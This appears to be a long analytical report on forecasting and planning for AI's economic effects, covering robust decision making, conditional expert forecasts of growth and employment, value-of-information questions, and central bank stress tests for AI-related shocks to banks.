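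According to the Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, ideas with more support in the US discussions included taxes on AI-generated wealth, broader collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance, more training, and public services that do not depend on having a job. The discussions about other countries favoured AI models trained on local data and a voice for workers in how employers use AI. US participants generally wanted training in both the "Slow" and "Fast" futures. Participants in the other discussions more often saw it as useful mainly in the "Slow" future, and preferred public investment and social protection in the "Fast" one.

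Unlike a simulation, votes show what people will support. Some groups wanted unemployment insurance to expand automatically at a set trigger, while others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. An RDM study might recommend the trigger without anyone noticing this obstacle. But nobody at the workshop measured how well the policies would work, and many participants doubted that their ideas were large enough for the "Fast" future. A simulation could estimate how fast jobs would have to disappear before each policy failed.

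In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) takes a similar approach with three views of the future of work, in which AI hollows out jobs, gradually reshapes them or creates new ones. He argues that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing which view is right.

Written futures are also more practical for many military questions. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren et al., 2016) applied RDM to the mix of munitions a military should buy, and a model can estimate how many missiles a campaign would use. But it is much harder to write equations for how a commander with four minutes to respond will react to a false alarm.

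### Choosing the futures and the pass mark

With RDM, analysts avoid choosing a single forecast, but the result still depends on which futures they include. In the retraining example, lowering the top of the range for capability from 50% to 40% cuts the share of failures from 38% to 24%. In the regret example, if the analysts add a fourth future in which A yields 5 and B yields 1, B's maximum regret rises to 4 while A's remains 3, so the recommendation switches to A.

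The pass mark matters as much. With a pass mark of 2, B passes in all three of the original futures and A passes in two. With a pass mark of 5, A passes in one and B in none. Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which policies are on the list. If the list also includes a reckless policy C that yields 9 in Future 1 and −5 in the other two, B's maximum regret becomes 5 and A's becomes 3. A now ranks above B, even though neither has changed and nobody would choose C.

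Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that "with no weights, library composition becomes the implicit weighting". They cite as a warning a set of 15 US emergency planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. The list of government capabilities drawn from those scenarios was also skewed towards terrorism.

Their own pilot study covers 28 scenarios of loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To limit bias, they chose three yes-or-no features for each kind of threat, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that combined the features in different ways. They then rated the capabilities a government would need in each scenario and ranked them under five decision rules.

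Most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries close to the top. If that result holds up, governments could start on both before agreeing how much risk to accept. But when a capability counted only if it would decisively change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use came first with 32%. The ratings are also limited, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

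In 2003, Lempert and his co-authors answered the objection by arguing that a set of futures only has to contain one close enough to the real future that a policy robust against it would also work in reality. A very wide set makes that more likely. Lempert also replies that computers can search for futures that contradict a recommendation. In an early application to climate policy, RAND researchers concluded that a carbon tax combined with technology subsidies was usually more robust than a tax alone. They had examined only a few of their model's 30 uncertain inputs, so they had an algorithm search the others for a plausible future that would overturn the conclusion, and it found none.

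Lempert thinks analysts should not choose the pass mark alone. He wants people with different values to judge the same simulated futures by their own standards and see where they disagree. In his 2025 essay, he also calls for using several models instead of one and for experts to develop solutions with the people affected.

This answers the objection well when the dispute is about numbers, but less convincingly when it is about causes that the model leaves out, such as a bank run. Wider discussion also doesn't guarantee agreement on a pass mark, since a worker who could lose a job and an investor who could gain from automation may want different ones. Analysts can still tell both of them which changes would reverse the recommendation. In the example with A and B, the case for B holds until someone shows that Future 1 is more likely than not, or that the fourth future is realistic.

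## Conditional forecasts from experts and forecasters

Two economists might both expect the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year until 2030, but for different reasons. One thinks AI will improve slowly. The other thinks AI will soon outperform most workers but that companies will take decades to adopt it. Asking each of them for a separate forecast under each AI scenario would reveal this disagreement.

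For an outcome Y and a set of scenarios s, exactly one of which must happen, the chance of Y is

P(Y) = Σ P(Y | s) × P(s)

People can disagree about P(s), the chance that AI advances as fast as in scenario s, or about P(Y | s), the chance of outcome Y if it does.

Expected growth is the average of the conditional growth forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition. In an invented example, mean growth is 4% under rapid AI progress and 2.125% otherwise. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, expected growth is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2.125 = 2.5%. Raising the chance to 50% lifts expected growth to 3.06%. Someone who keeps the 20% chance but expects 10% growth under rapid progress gets 3.7%, so disagreement about the effects of rapid progress can change the forecast more than disagreement about its probability.

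Conditional medians, unlike conditional means, can't be averaged by probability to get the overall forecast. If growth will be 10% under rapid progress, which has a 20% chance, and 2% otherwise, the mean is 3.6% but the median is 2%, and it stays there until the chance of rapid progress reaches 50%. A median forecast can therefore be moderate even when the forecaster sees a real chance of an extreme outcome.

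### Growth and jobs under three AI scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put questions of this kind to five groups between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average. Most of the results combine the AI company staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts".

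Each person gave a probability to three scenarios for the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do half of those that take a person a day | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | AI matches or beats every human freelancer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
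| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Load one in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it. In terms of the m × d example, they specify capability, and the forecaster has to estimate adoption.

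The median forecasts were:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth to 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Yearly growth to 2030, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

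The study's headline figure of around 4% growth under rapid progress is the combined median forecast of economists and AI experts for the late 2040s. Every growth forecast in the table is far below the 18% in Korinek and Suh's model. Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

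Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025, and economists expect it to fall even if AI progress is slow, partly because the population is ageing. They forecast 59.2% for 2050 in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. The gap of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

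The median economist expects unemployment in 2030 to be 5% in the slow scenario and 6% in the rapid one, well below the 10.2% in Citrini's memo. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Combining it with the participation forecasts for 2030, 61.5% in the slow scenario and 59.3% in the rapid one, gives a rough estimate of employment. With 270 million adults, about 7 million fewer people would be working in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but only 1.3 million more would count as unemployed, so a government that watched only the unemployment rate would miss most of the loss.

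The medians also don't show the risk of a severe drop in participation. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges of uncertainty and found about a one-in-seven chance that participation in 2050 would be below 45% under rapid progress. Since economists give that scenario a 14% chance, it adds roughly 2 percentage points to the overall probability of participation below 45%.

### What the forecasters disagree about

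Karger and colleagues then split the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

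Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. Of the disagreement, 98% concerns the effects of AI and 2% the speed of its progress. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about speed for 0.2%. By contrast, Cunningham had concluded from his collection of published estimates that forecasters mostly disagree about AI capabilities.

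The 0.3% is less decisive than it looks because it partly reflects the economists' belief that even very capable AI will add little to growth. It is calculated by multiplying the variance in the probabilities they give to rapid progress by the square of the difference in average growth between rapid progress and the other scenarios. That difference is only about one percentage point. At ten points, the same disagreement about speed would produce a hundred times as much variance. Cunningham's collection included estimates of up to 30 points a year, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may lack people with the most extreme views.

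Forecasters given the same scenario may also disagree about AI itself. The "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one forecaster may imagine far more capable systems than another. The scenarios stop at 2030, so two people who agree on AI's abilities in that year may disagree about the next twenty years. The calculation counts both kinds of disagreement as disagreement about economic effects. The second kind affects only the 2050 forecasts, so the finding is more convincing for 2030.

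Forecasts of growth and jobs are also linked. In the rapid-progress scenario, economists who expect growth of at least 5% a year to 2030 have a median participation forecast of 46.6% for 2050, compared with 58% for the other economists. The overall median of 55% combines forecasts from people who expect AI to transform both growth and work with those from people who expect it to transform neither.

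### Removing incoherent answers

Someone who forecasts growth of 2%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios cannot coherently forecast 5% overall. Karger and colleagues checked for seven kinds of problem and invited the experts and superforecasters to revise any flagged answers. They then excluded answers only when the overall forecast fell outside the range of the person's own three conditional forecasts.

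Their check of the probability formula flagged an answer only if the overall forecast differed from the weighted average of the conditional forecasts by more than five times the overall forecast. For someone who forecast 2.5% growth, the gap had to exceed 12.5 percentage points, so the check could catch typing errors but few ordinary inconsistencies.

The main results hold without the excluded answers. Economists' overall growth forecast stayed at 2.5%. Under rapid progress, the growth forecast to 2030 fell from 3.5% to 3.3% among economists and from 4.0% to 3.7% among AI experts. The public's medians also changed little, even though only 261 of the 401 public respondents remained in the growth results.

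Correcting for which economists answered had a larger effect. Those who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave some answers up to 13 times as much weight as others. Under rapid progress, this lowered the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s from 4.0% to 3.5%, and their participation forecast for 2050 from 58% to 55%.

For growth to 2030, the variance calculation also excluded 7% of the economists' forecasts and 38% of the public's, because their stated uncertainty implied a negative variance for the slow and moderate scenarios. The calculation does not work with these forecasts, so researchers cannot test the effect of excluding them by adding them back.

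The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts every month, gave its members a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% median in the main study, but the overall growth forecast was again 2.5%. Under the formula, ten extra points of probability raise the overall forecast by only 0.1 percentage points if rapid progress adds about one point to growth.

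Both surveys closed before METR's November findings led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. A reader who now thinks rapid progress is much more likely can change P(s) and keep the conditional forecasts, but only if the new evidence doesn't change those too. It could change them if, for example, AI reaches the "rapid" level in 2027 instead of late 2030, because companies would have three more years to adopt it.

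### Finding the question that would change a forecast most

Conditional forecasts are useful only if their conditions are informative. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find such conditions for forecasting whether AI will reduce the human population to fewer than 5,000 before 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each to name events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change their estimate of this risk.

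A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the probability of the final outcome at each branch. The team turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, c, and the chance of the final outcome, U, if the event did or did not happen. The value of a question is the average change in belief that its answer would bring:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

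D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

VOI can be at most −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p = P(U). Dividing VOI by this maximum gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the answer would remove on average.

Suppose a finance ministry puts the chance of 10% unemployment in 2030 at 10%. It considers asking whether large employers will halve their hiring of office staff by 2028, which it thinks has a 20% chance of happening. A yes would raise the probability of 10% unemployment to 30%, and a no would lower it to 5%. On average, the answer would remove about 14% of the uncertainty. A more dramatic event might raise the probability to 90% but have only a 1% chance of happening. Asking about it would remove only about 5.5% of the uncertainty, because the answer will almost certainly be no.

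McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. Even so, answering the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove only 6.3% of the uncertainty. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, scored 1.7%, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites. The ranking is tentative because there were only eight forecasters, and some of their estimates took a minute or less. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) later opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasts.

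People with different views of AI risk find different questions most informative. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity without changing each other's views much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports on a follow-up study, with 22 participants, of which events would change those views. People worried about AI would learn most from progress in making it safe. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

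Citrini and Citadel could use the same approach by each stating its chance of 10% unemployment in 2028 if postings for software engineers fell by half in 2027, and its chance if they did not. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* also suggests putting one's own probabilities into the other person's causal structure. If Citadel did this with Citrini's story and still got a low chance of 10% unemployment, the dispute would mainly be about the probabilities, whereas a high chance would mean it was mainly about the structure.

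Two forecasters may agree that a question is a good one, but the answer may not bring their forecasts closer together. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also measure how much an answer would narrow the gap between two forecasters. The result can be negative, because the forecasters may expect to interpret the same event so differently that they would disagree more after it happened.

### How wording changes the answer

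The wording of a scenario is an assumption that can change the forecast. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Wording probably explains part of this 69-year gap, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that outperforms humans at every task should be able to do almost any job. Some respondents may also have allowed extra time for companies to adopt the technology. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

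If an analyst takes P(s) from a question about tasks and P(Y | s) from a question about full automation, s refers to a different event in each, so the combined probability is not a valid forecast, even though it may look precise.

The March study involved similar choices. Respondents estimated the chance that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match for the world in 2030, and were told that an earlier group had expected 22.3% of such a panel to pick "rapid". They also saw a chart of past growth beside the growth question. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that historical data may have kept the forecasts too close to the past. They could have measured this effect by hiding the chart from half the respondents.

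Each scenario also combines progress in office work, research and robotics. Respondents who didn't follow the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. That mixture is closer to Citrini's story than any of the three scenarios is, because software agents can replace financial advisers without advances in robotics. A separate scenario with that mixture would test the story more directly.

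### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

P(Y | s) is the chance of Y in worlds where s happens, and those worlds may differ from other worlds in more than s. For example, rapid AI progress is more likely in a world with heavy investment and no war over Taiwan, and that world's economy would probably grow faster even without better AI. Karger and colleagues warn that the gap between their slow and rapid forecasts is not a clean estimate of AI's effect. The links in conditional trees also need not be causal.

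The difference could mislead a government that wants to prevent a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relations between two nuclear powers are equally likely to be tense or calm. The chance of nuclear use is 2% if they are tense and 0.2% if they are calm, and software that recommends targets has no effect on it. But the two states install the software in 80% of tense periods and only 20% of calm ones. The conditional forecasts are then:

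P(nuclear use | software) = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 1.64%

P(nuclear use | no software) = 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%

Both forecasts are correct, and the risk is almost three times as high when the software is present, but banning it would not prevent any wars. The forecasts are still useful as a warning, because learning that both sides had installed the software would be a reason to think war more likely. To estimate the effect of a ban, forecasters would have to compare cases with the same level of tension, or predict what would happen if someone removed the software and changed nothing else.

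Economic policies raise the same problem. A government is most likely to guarantee everyone a job when work is scarce, so labor force participation might be low when it does, even if the policy helps. Karger and colleagues avoided this by asking for each policy's effect apart from the conditions that might lead a government to adopt it. The median economist thought a job guarantee would raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or by two under rapid AI progress, and a basic income of $1,000 a month would lower it by two.

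Better wording makes the question causal, but the answers are still opinions. There is some direct evidence for retraining, which 72% of the economists supported. Karger and colleagues cite a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The study found that the programme shortened unemployment by almost four months on average. Those workers could move into jobs that imports did not threaten, so the benefit would probably be smaller if AI were taking over the new occupations too.

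## Central banks' stress tests for AI shocks

GATE and Korinek and colleagues' model leave out defaults, so neither can show whether mass job loss or a crash in AI shares would damage banks. Supervisors study that question with stress tests. They choose a severe scenario, and they or the banks calculate how much capital each bank would have left at the end.

### From a scenario to a capital ratio

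A bank's capital is the money its shareholders would lose before depositors and other lenders lost anything. Supervisors compare it with the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

A bank with $14 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 14%. Most tests use Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), the strictest measure of capital, which consists mainly of shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept.

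The scenario gives a path for variables such as unemployment, interest rates and property prices, often over three years. When unemployment rises, more borrowers default. When share and bond prices fall, the bank loses money on its holdings. It still earns interest and fees and pays its staff. The tester adds up the gains and losses and compares the resulting capital ratio with a minimum.

Suppose the bank with a 14% ratio must stay above 7% and loses half a percentage point for each point of extra unemployment. Its ratio would fall to about 11% with the rise of about six points in Citrini's memo, and to about 10% with the 8.1-point rise in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. The bank would pass both tests.

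The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tests banks around the world in this way. In October 2025, the IMF published the results of a severe recession scenario for 669 banks in 29 countries, which hold 74% of global bank assets. Their combined CET1 ratio changed as follows:

| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ratio at the start | 13.0 |
| Loan losses | −4.8 |
| Operating costs | −6.8 |
| Net interest income | +11.5 |
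| Everything else, including fees, tax and dividends | −0.6 |
| Ratio at the end | 12.3 |

Net interest income is what banks earn on loans and bonds minus what they pay depositors and lenders. It changes the ratio more than any other item, so the result depends on it at least as much as on loan losses. If it had been a tenth lower, the ratio would have fallen by about 1.9 points instead of 0.7, before any savings on tax and dividends.

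### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test begins with the bad outcome and looks for a scenario that would cause it. For the invented bank, the rise in unemployment that brings it to the minimum is

(14 − 7) / 0.5 = 14 points

This 14-point rise in unemployment is a threshold value, like the adoption rate at which the retraining budget ran out. It is far larger than the rise in Citrini's memo. But if falling demand doubled the job losses in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment would rise by about 16 points and the bank would fall below its minimum.

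The threshold depends on the assumption that each point of unemployment costs the bank half a point of capital. If the people losing their jobs were high earners with large mortgages, each point might cost a full point of capital. The threshold would then be seven points, and the bank would fail in the extreme scenario even without the fall in demand.

Supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) had 110 banks carry out a reverse stress test in 2026. According to ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), each bank had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would cut its CET1 ratio by at least three points, a large loss rather than failure. For the invented bank, a three-point cut would mean six points of extra unemployment.

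The banks mostly chose wars, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East, and others described tensions in the Taiwan Strait. The exercise was not about AI, but a bank could use the same procedure for an AI shock, and the supervisor would not have to decide in advance which AI shock was most dangerous.

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to lose three points. A bank might need a large shock because it has few risky loans or because its model underestimates losses. If the invented bank's model used a loss of only 0.1 points for each one-point rise in unemployment, unemployment would have to rise by 30 points for the bank to lose three. The bank would look very safe, but the supervisor should then check whether the 0.1 figure is too low.

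### Three different AI shocks

An AI shock could affect banks in at least three ways, and a bank may be safe from one but not another.

One shock is a fall in AI share prices and investment, which would hurt those who borrowed to fund that investment. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 "circular" deals since 2023, in which AI companies finance one another in return for future business. The deals involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, against $1.4 trillion in promised revenue. If one company in such a deal gets into trouble, its partners' expected revenue and the value of the debt both fall. Companies that run the largest data centres now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown,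 spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

The damage from a correction could spread beyond AI companies. In The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, Vamvakidis says a correction would reduce both wealth and investment. Shareholders who feel poorer would spend less, and builders and chip suppliers would lose orders.

Mass job loss has nearly the opposite cause, because it requires AI to work well. Banks would lose money on mortgages, credit cards and loans to shops whose customers have less to spend. *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* reports that in an ordinary US Federal Reserve test, 32 large banks would lose $708 billion in a hypothetical scenario, nearly a third of it on credit cards, and their CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. The banks' revenue, $719 billion before loan losses, would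 offset much of the damage. In Citrini's story, well-paid workers lose their jobs first, so mortgages might account for a larger share of losses than in an ordinary recession.

Successful AI can also hurt banks by weakening the companies they lend to. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, notes that fears of disruption by AI contributed to sell-offs in software shares in early 2026. These fears also raised doubts about private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders that have lent heavily to software firms. A bank that finances both data centres and software firms could lose on the data centres if AI disappoints and on the software firms if it succeeds, so a single AI scenario cannot test both risks.

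The third shock would come from AI trading systems that all sell at once, which economists call herding. Suppose 100 firms each have a system that sells on 10% of days. If the systems decide independently, an average of ten firms sell each day, and more than 20 sell on fewer than one day in a thousand. If all the firms use the same model and data, all 100 sell on the same 10% of days. The average is still ten a day, so a supervisor who looked only at average sales, or examined each firm separately, would see no difference.

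The IMF wrote in its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* that AI could bring benefits such as better risk management, but could also make markets faster and more volatile under stress. Breeden said in April 2026 that financial firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in ways that endangered the whole financial system. She expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, because firms intended to use AI more.

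### The IMF's October 2026 test

The IMF has run a stress test that includes the first kind of shock. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in the test's adverse scenario, banks holding 22% of global bank assets ended with capital ratios below regulatory limits, compared with 18% a year earlier. They still judge the global banking system resilient overall.

newmoney's *ΔΝΤ*, a Greek news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, describes the assumptions. Over three years, geopolitical tensions worsen, world trade fragments, energy supplies are short and investors sharply lower their valuations of AI companies. Government bond yields also jump and growth slows. The IMF counted a bank as weak if its core capital fell below 7%, and 110 banks did so.

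A bank classed as weak has not necessarily failed, because the 7% threshold includes a 2.5% buffer above the 4.5% minimum. The largest banks have higher thresholds. In the 2025 test, 82 banks fell below their threshold, but those below 4.5% held only about 1% of global bank assets and would have needed $25 billion to return to that minimum. Seventeen of the 669 banks fell below 7% even in the IMF's baseline forecast, so the recession did not cause all of the weakness.

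The 22% figure also doesn't isolate the damage from falling AI valuations. To measure that, the IMF would have to rerun the scenario without the fall and compare the results. The regional results weakly suggest that energy and trade did much of the damage. According to newmoney, Asian banks outside China lost the most capital, followed by European banks, while strong profits protected North American banks. Since American companies lead the AI boom, one might expect American banks to have done worse if AI losses had dominated. However, their high profits could also have hidden large AI losses.

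### Whether 22% and 18% are comparable

The scenario changed between the two years, so the rise from 18% to 22% may not mean that banks became more fragile. The 2025 scenario, which did not include an AI shock, is described by the IMF as stagflation, a recession with high inflation. It included an extra 10% on tariffs, disrupted supply chains and a one-point rise in central banks' interest rates. In the scenario, investors worried about government debt also demanded an extra three to five percentage points on long-term bonds.

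Each year's result depends on both the condition of the banks and the severity of the scenario, and the published rise could come from either. Running the IMF's 2025 scenario on the banks of 2026 would help separate the two. If, hypothetically, that test found 17% of assets in weak banks, the banks would have become slightly stronger and the rise would come from a harsher scenario. If it found 21%, weaker banks would explain most of the rise.

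newmoney quotes Vamvakidis as saying that each year's scenario reflects the risks that seemed most important at the time, while the method stays the same. This keeps the tests relevant, but the results can't serve as a thermometer of banks' health. The IMF recognised a similar problem when the share of assets in weak banks fell from almost a third in 2023 to 18% in 2025. It credited higher capital for most of the improvement, but also noted that long-term interest rates rose further above short-term ones in the new scenario, which increased banks' income.

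The sample of banks can also change. The IMF tested nearly 900 banks in 2023, over 200 more than in 2025. newmoney reports 88 weak banks in the 2025 test, while the IMF's report from that year gives 82. A later recalculation might explain the difference.

A fixed cut-off can also exaggerate small changes. If the capital ratios of banks with 4% of global assets slipped from 7.1% to 6.9%, the reported share of assets in weak banks would rise from 18% to 22%. The result also depends on which banks count as weak. When the IMF, in its 2025 report, included banks that lost at least five percentage points of capital, the number of weak banks rose from 82 to 137 and their share of assets from 18% to 25%. That difference was larger than the change between the two tests, which were a year apart.

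### Tests still in preparation

In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April 2026. She rejected the committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, but agreed that stress tests were useful because AI's future path is so uncertain.

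According to her letter, Bank staff were studying a range of scenarios for AI investment, development and adoption so that the Bank's wider stress tests would cover the plausible outcomes. They were also adding AI to tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruptions. A joint group of authorities and firms had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. The Bank and foreign partners were developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd.

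The letter contains no results for banks' capital, and the Bank does not appear to have published any from an AI-specific test since, so the committee's recommendation is still only partly met. The scenario work could still improve later tests, especially if it covers both AI succeeding and AI failing.

The Federal Reserve is at a similar stage. On 16 November 2026 its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that staff had begun using simple models to generate scenarios. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports three outcomes that Warsh described. In one, workers and owners of capital share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average and nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In another, automation raises unemployment. In the third, AI disappoints investors and the economy slows.

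Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and added that the most accurate scenario was probably one that staff had not drawn up. He also warned of attacks on critical infrastructure. To turn the two bad economic outcomes into bank tests, the Fed would have to set figures for unemployment, interest rates and asset prices, then calculate each bank's losses. It already does this for ordinary recessions, so choosing the figures would be the hard part.

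The ECB published a special article on AI in November, Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, but its 2026 bank test concerned geopolitical risk. The work of the four institutions compares as follows:

| Institution | Work | Part played by AI | Outcome for banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2025 | Test run | None | 18% of assets in weak banks |
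| IMF, 2026 | Test run | Fall in AI valuations, among other shocks | 22% of assets in weak banks |
| ECB, 2026 | Reverse test run by 110 banks | None in the instructions | Scenarios that cost each bank at least three points |
| Bank of England, April 2026 | Scenario analysis and simulations under way | Investment, adoption and trading agents | None published |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Scenarios described | Shared gains, job loss or disappointment | None published |

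So of the three AI shocks, only the fall in AI valuations has been included in a completed test here, and only in combination with other shocks.

### Who chooses the severity

The authority that runs a stress test usually decides how severe the scenario is, which can determine whether a bank passes. The invented bank ends with 9% and passes if unemployment rises by ten points, but ends with 6.5% and fails if it rises by 15. Supervisors also have a reason to avoid very harsh scenarios, because publishing a list of failing banks could start the run they want to prevent. The IMF does not publish results for individual banks.

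Supervisors often defend their choice with historical data. ECB Banking Supervision based its three-point target on the past 15 to 20 years, which include the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. In years when a country's banks lost capital, the median loss was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. Banks could choose a higher target, and around a fifth did. Past losses are a reasonable standard for wars and recessions with precedents, but they don't show how much banks would lose if high earners lost their jobs permanently.

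Assumptions about government support also affect a scenario's severity. In its 2025 scenario, the IMF let governments of large economies support demand unless their debts were high. ECB Banking Supervision did not let banks assume any new government help, although they could assume changes in interest rates. The ECB's stricter rule seems better for testing an AI shock, since Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high debt and inflation leave governments much less room to respond than in the past.

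### When every bank sells

A test that examines banks one at a time can miss the damage they do to one another. Suppose a shock leaves 20 banks like the invented one with ratios of 9%, and each plans to sell bonds to strengthen its position. One bank could sell without moving the price, but if all 20 sell together, the price might fall far enough to lower each bank's ratio by another 2.5 points, to 6.5%.

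ECB Banking Supervision found signs of this problem in its reverse stress test. Many banks planned similar rescue measures, which may work less well if many banks use them at once. Some also expected their lending to keep growing in a crisis, which would protect their projected income.

A bank with enough capital to cover its losses can also fail if depositors and lenders withdraw money faster than it can sell assets. It may have to sell those assets at low prices, and the resulting losses reduce its capital. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) argues that stress tests may miss this interaction between cash and capital, along with sudden changes in market sentiment, and recommends that they also cover risks from other financial firms. ECB Banking Supervision found that many banks handled the link between capital and cash poorly in their own tests.

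The IMF's 2025 calculation fills part of this gap. It included the cost of raising cash under stress. In a separate run, the IMF assumed that banks' loans to other financial firms, such as investment funds and private lenders, became riskier and that those firms borrowed all the credit banks had promised them. This lowered the average ratio by a further 1.2 points for euro area banks and 0.65 points for US banks. newmoney reports that US banks' loans and promised credit to such firms rose from 119% to 134% of their Tier 1 capital in a year.

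But the size of the extra shock was an input to the calculation. In a real crisis, it would depend on how banks, funds and companies reacted to one another, and an AI slump could leave many of them needing cash in the same week.

### Why passing one scenario says little about another

A bank can pass one stress test and still be vulnerable to a different shock. In the IMF's 2025 scenario, long-term interest rates rose, so banks earned more on new loans while their loan losses grew. Widespread job loss might lead central banks to cut rates instead. In ECB Banking Supervision's exercise, lower interest income was a common cause of losses when banks assumed falling rates and long-term rates below short-term ones.

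Suppose unemployment rises by ten points, which reduces a hypothetical bank's capital ratio to 9%. If interest rates also rise, higher interest income adds one point and the bank ends at 10%. If rates fall, the ratio drops three points to 6% and the bank fails. Testing the bank only with rising rates would therefore miss that the same job losses can make it fail.

Supervisors can respond by running more scenarios. ECB Banking Supervision wants banks to make exploratory scenarios a key part of managing risk, partly because the 110 banks identified such different events that could cause the same loss. The Bank of England hopes its AI scenarios will widen the range of outcomes its tests cover. Additional scenarios help most when they have different causes, since ten versions of a crash in AI shares would reveal little about mass unemployment.

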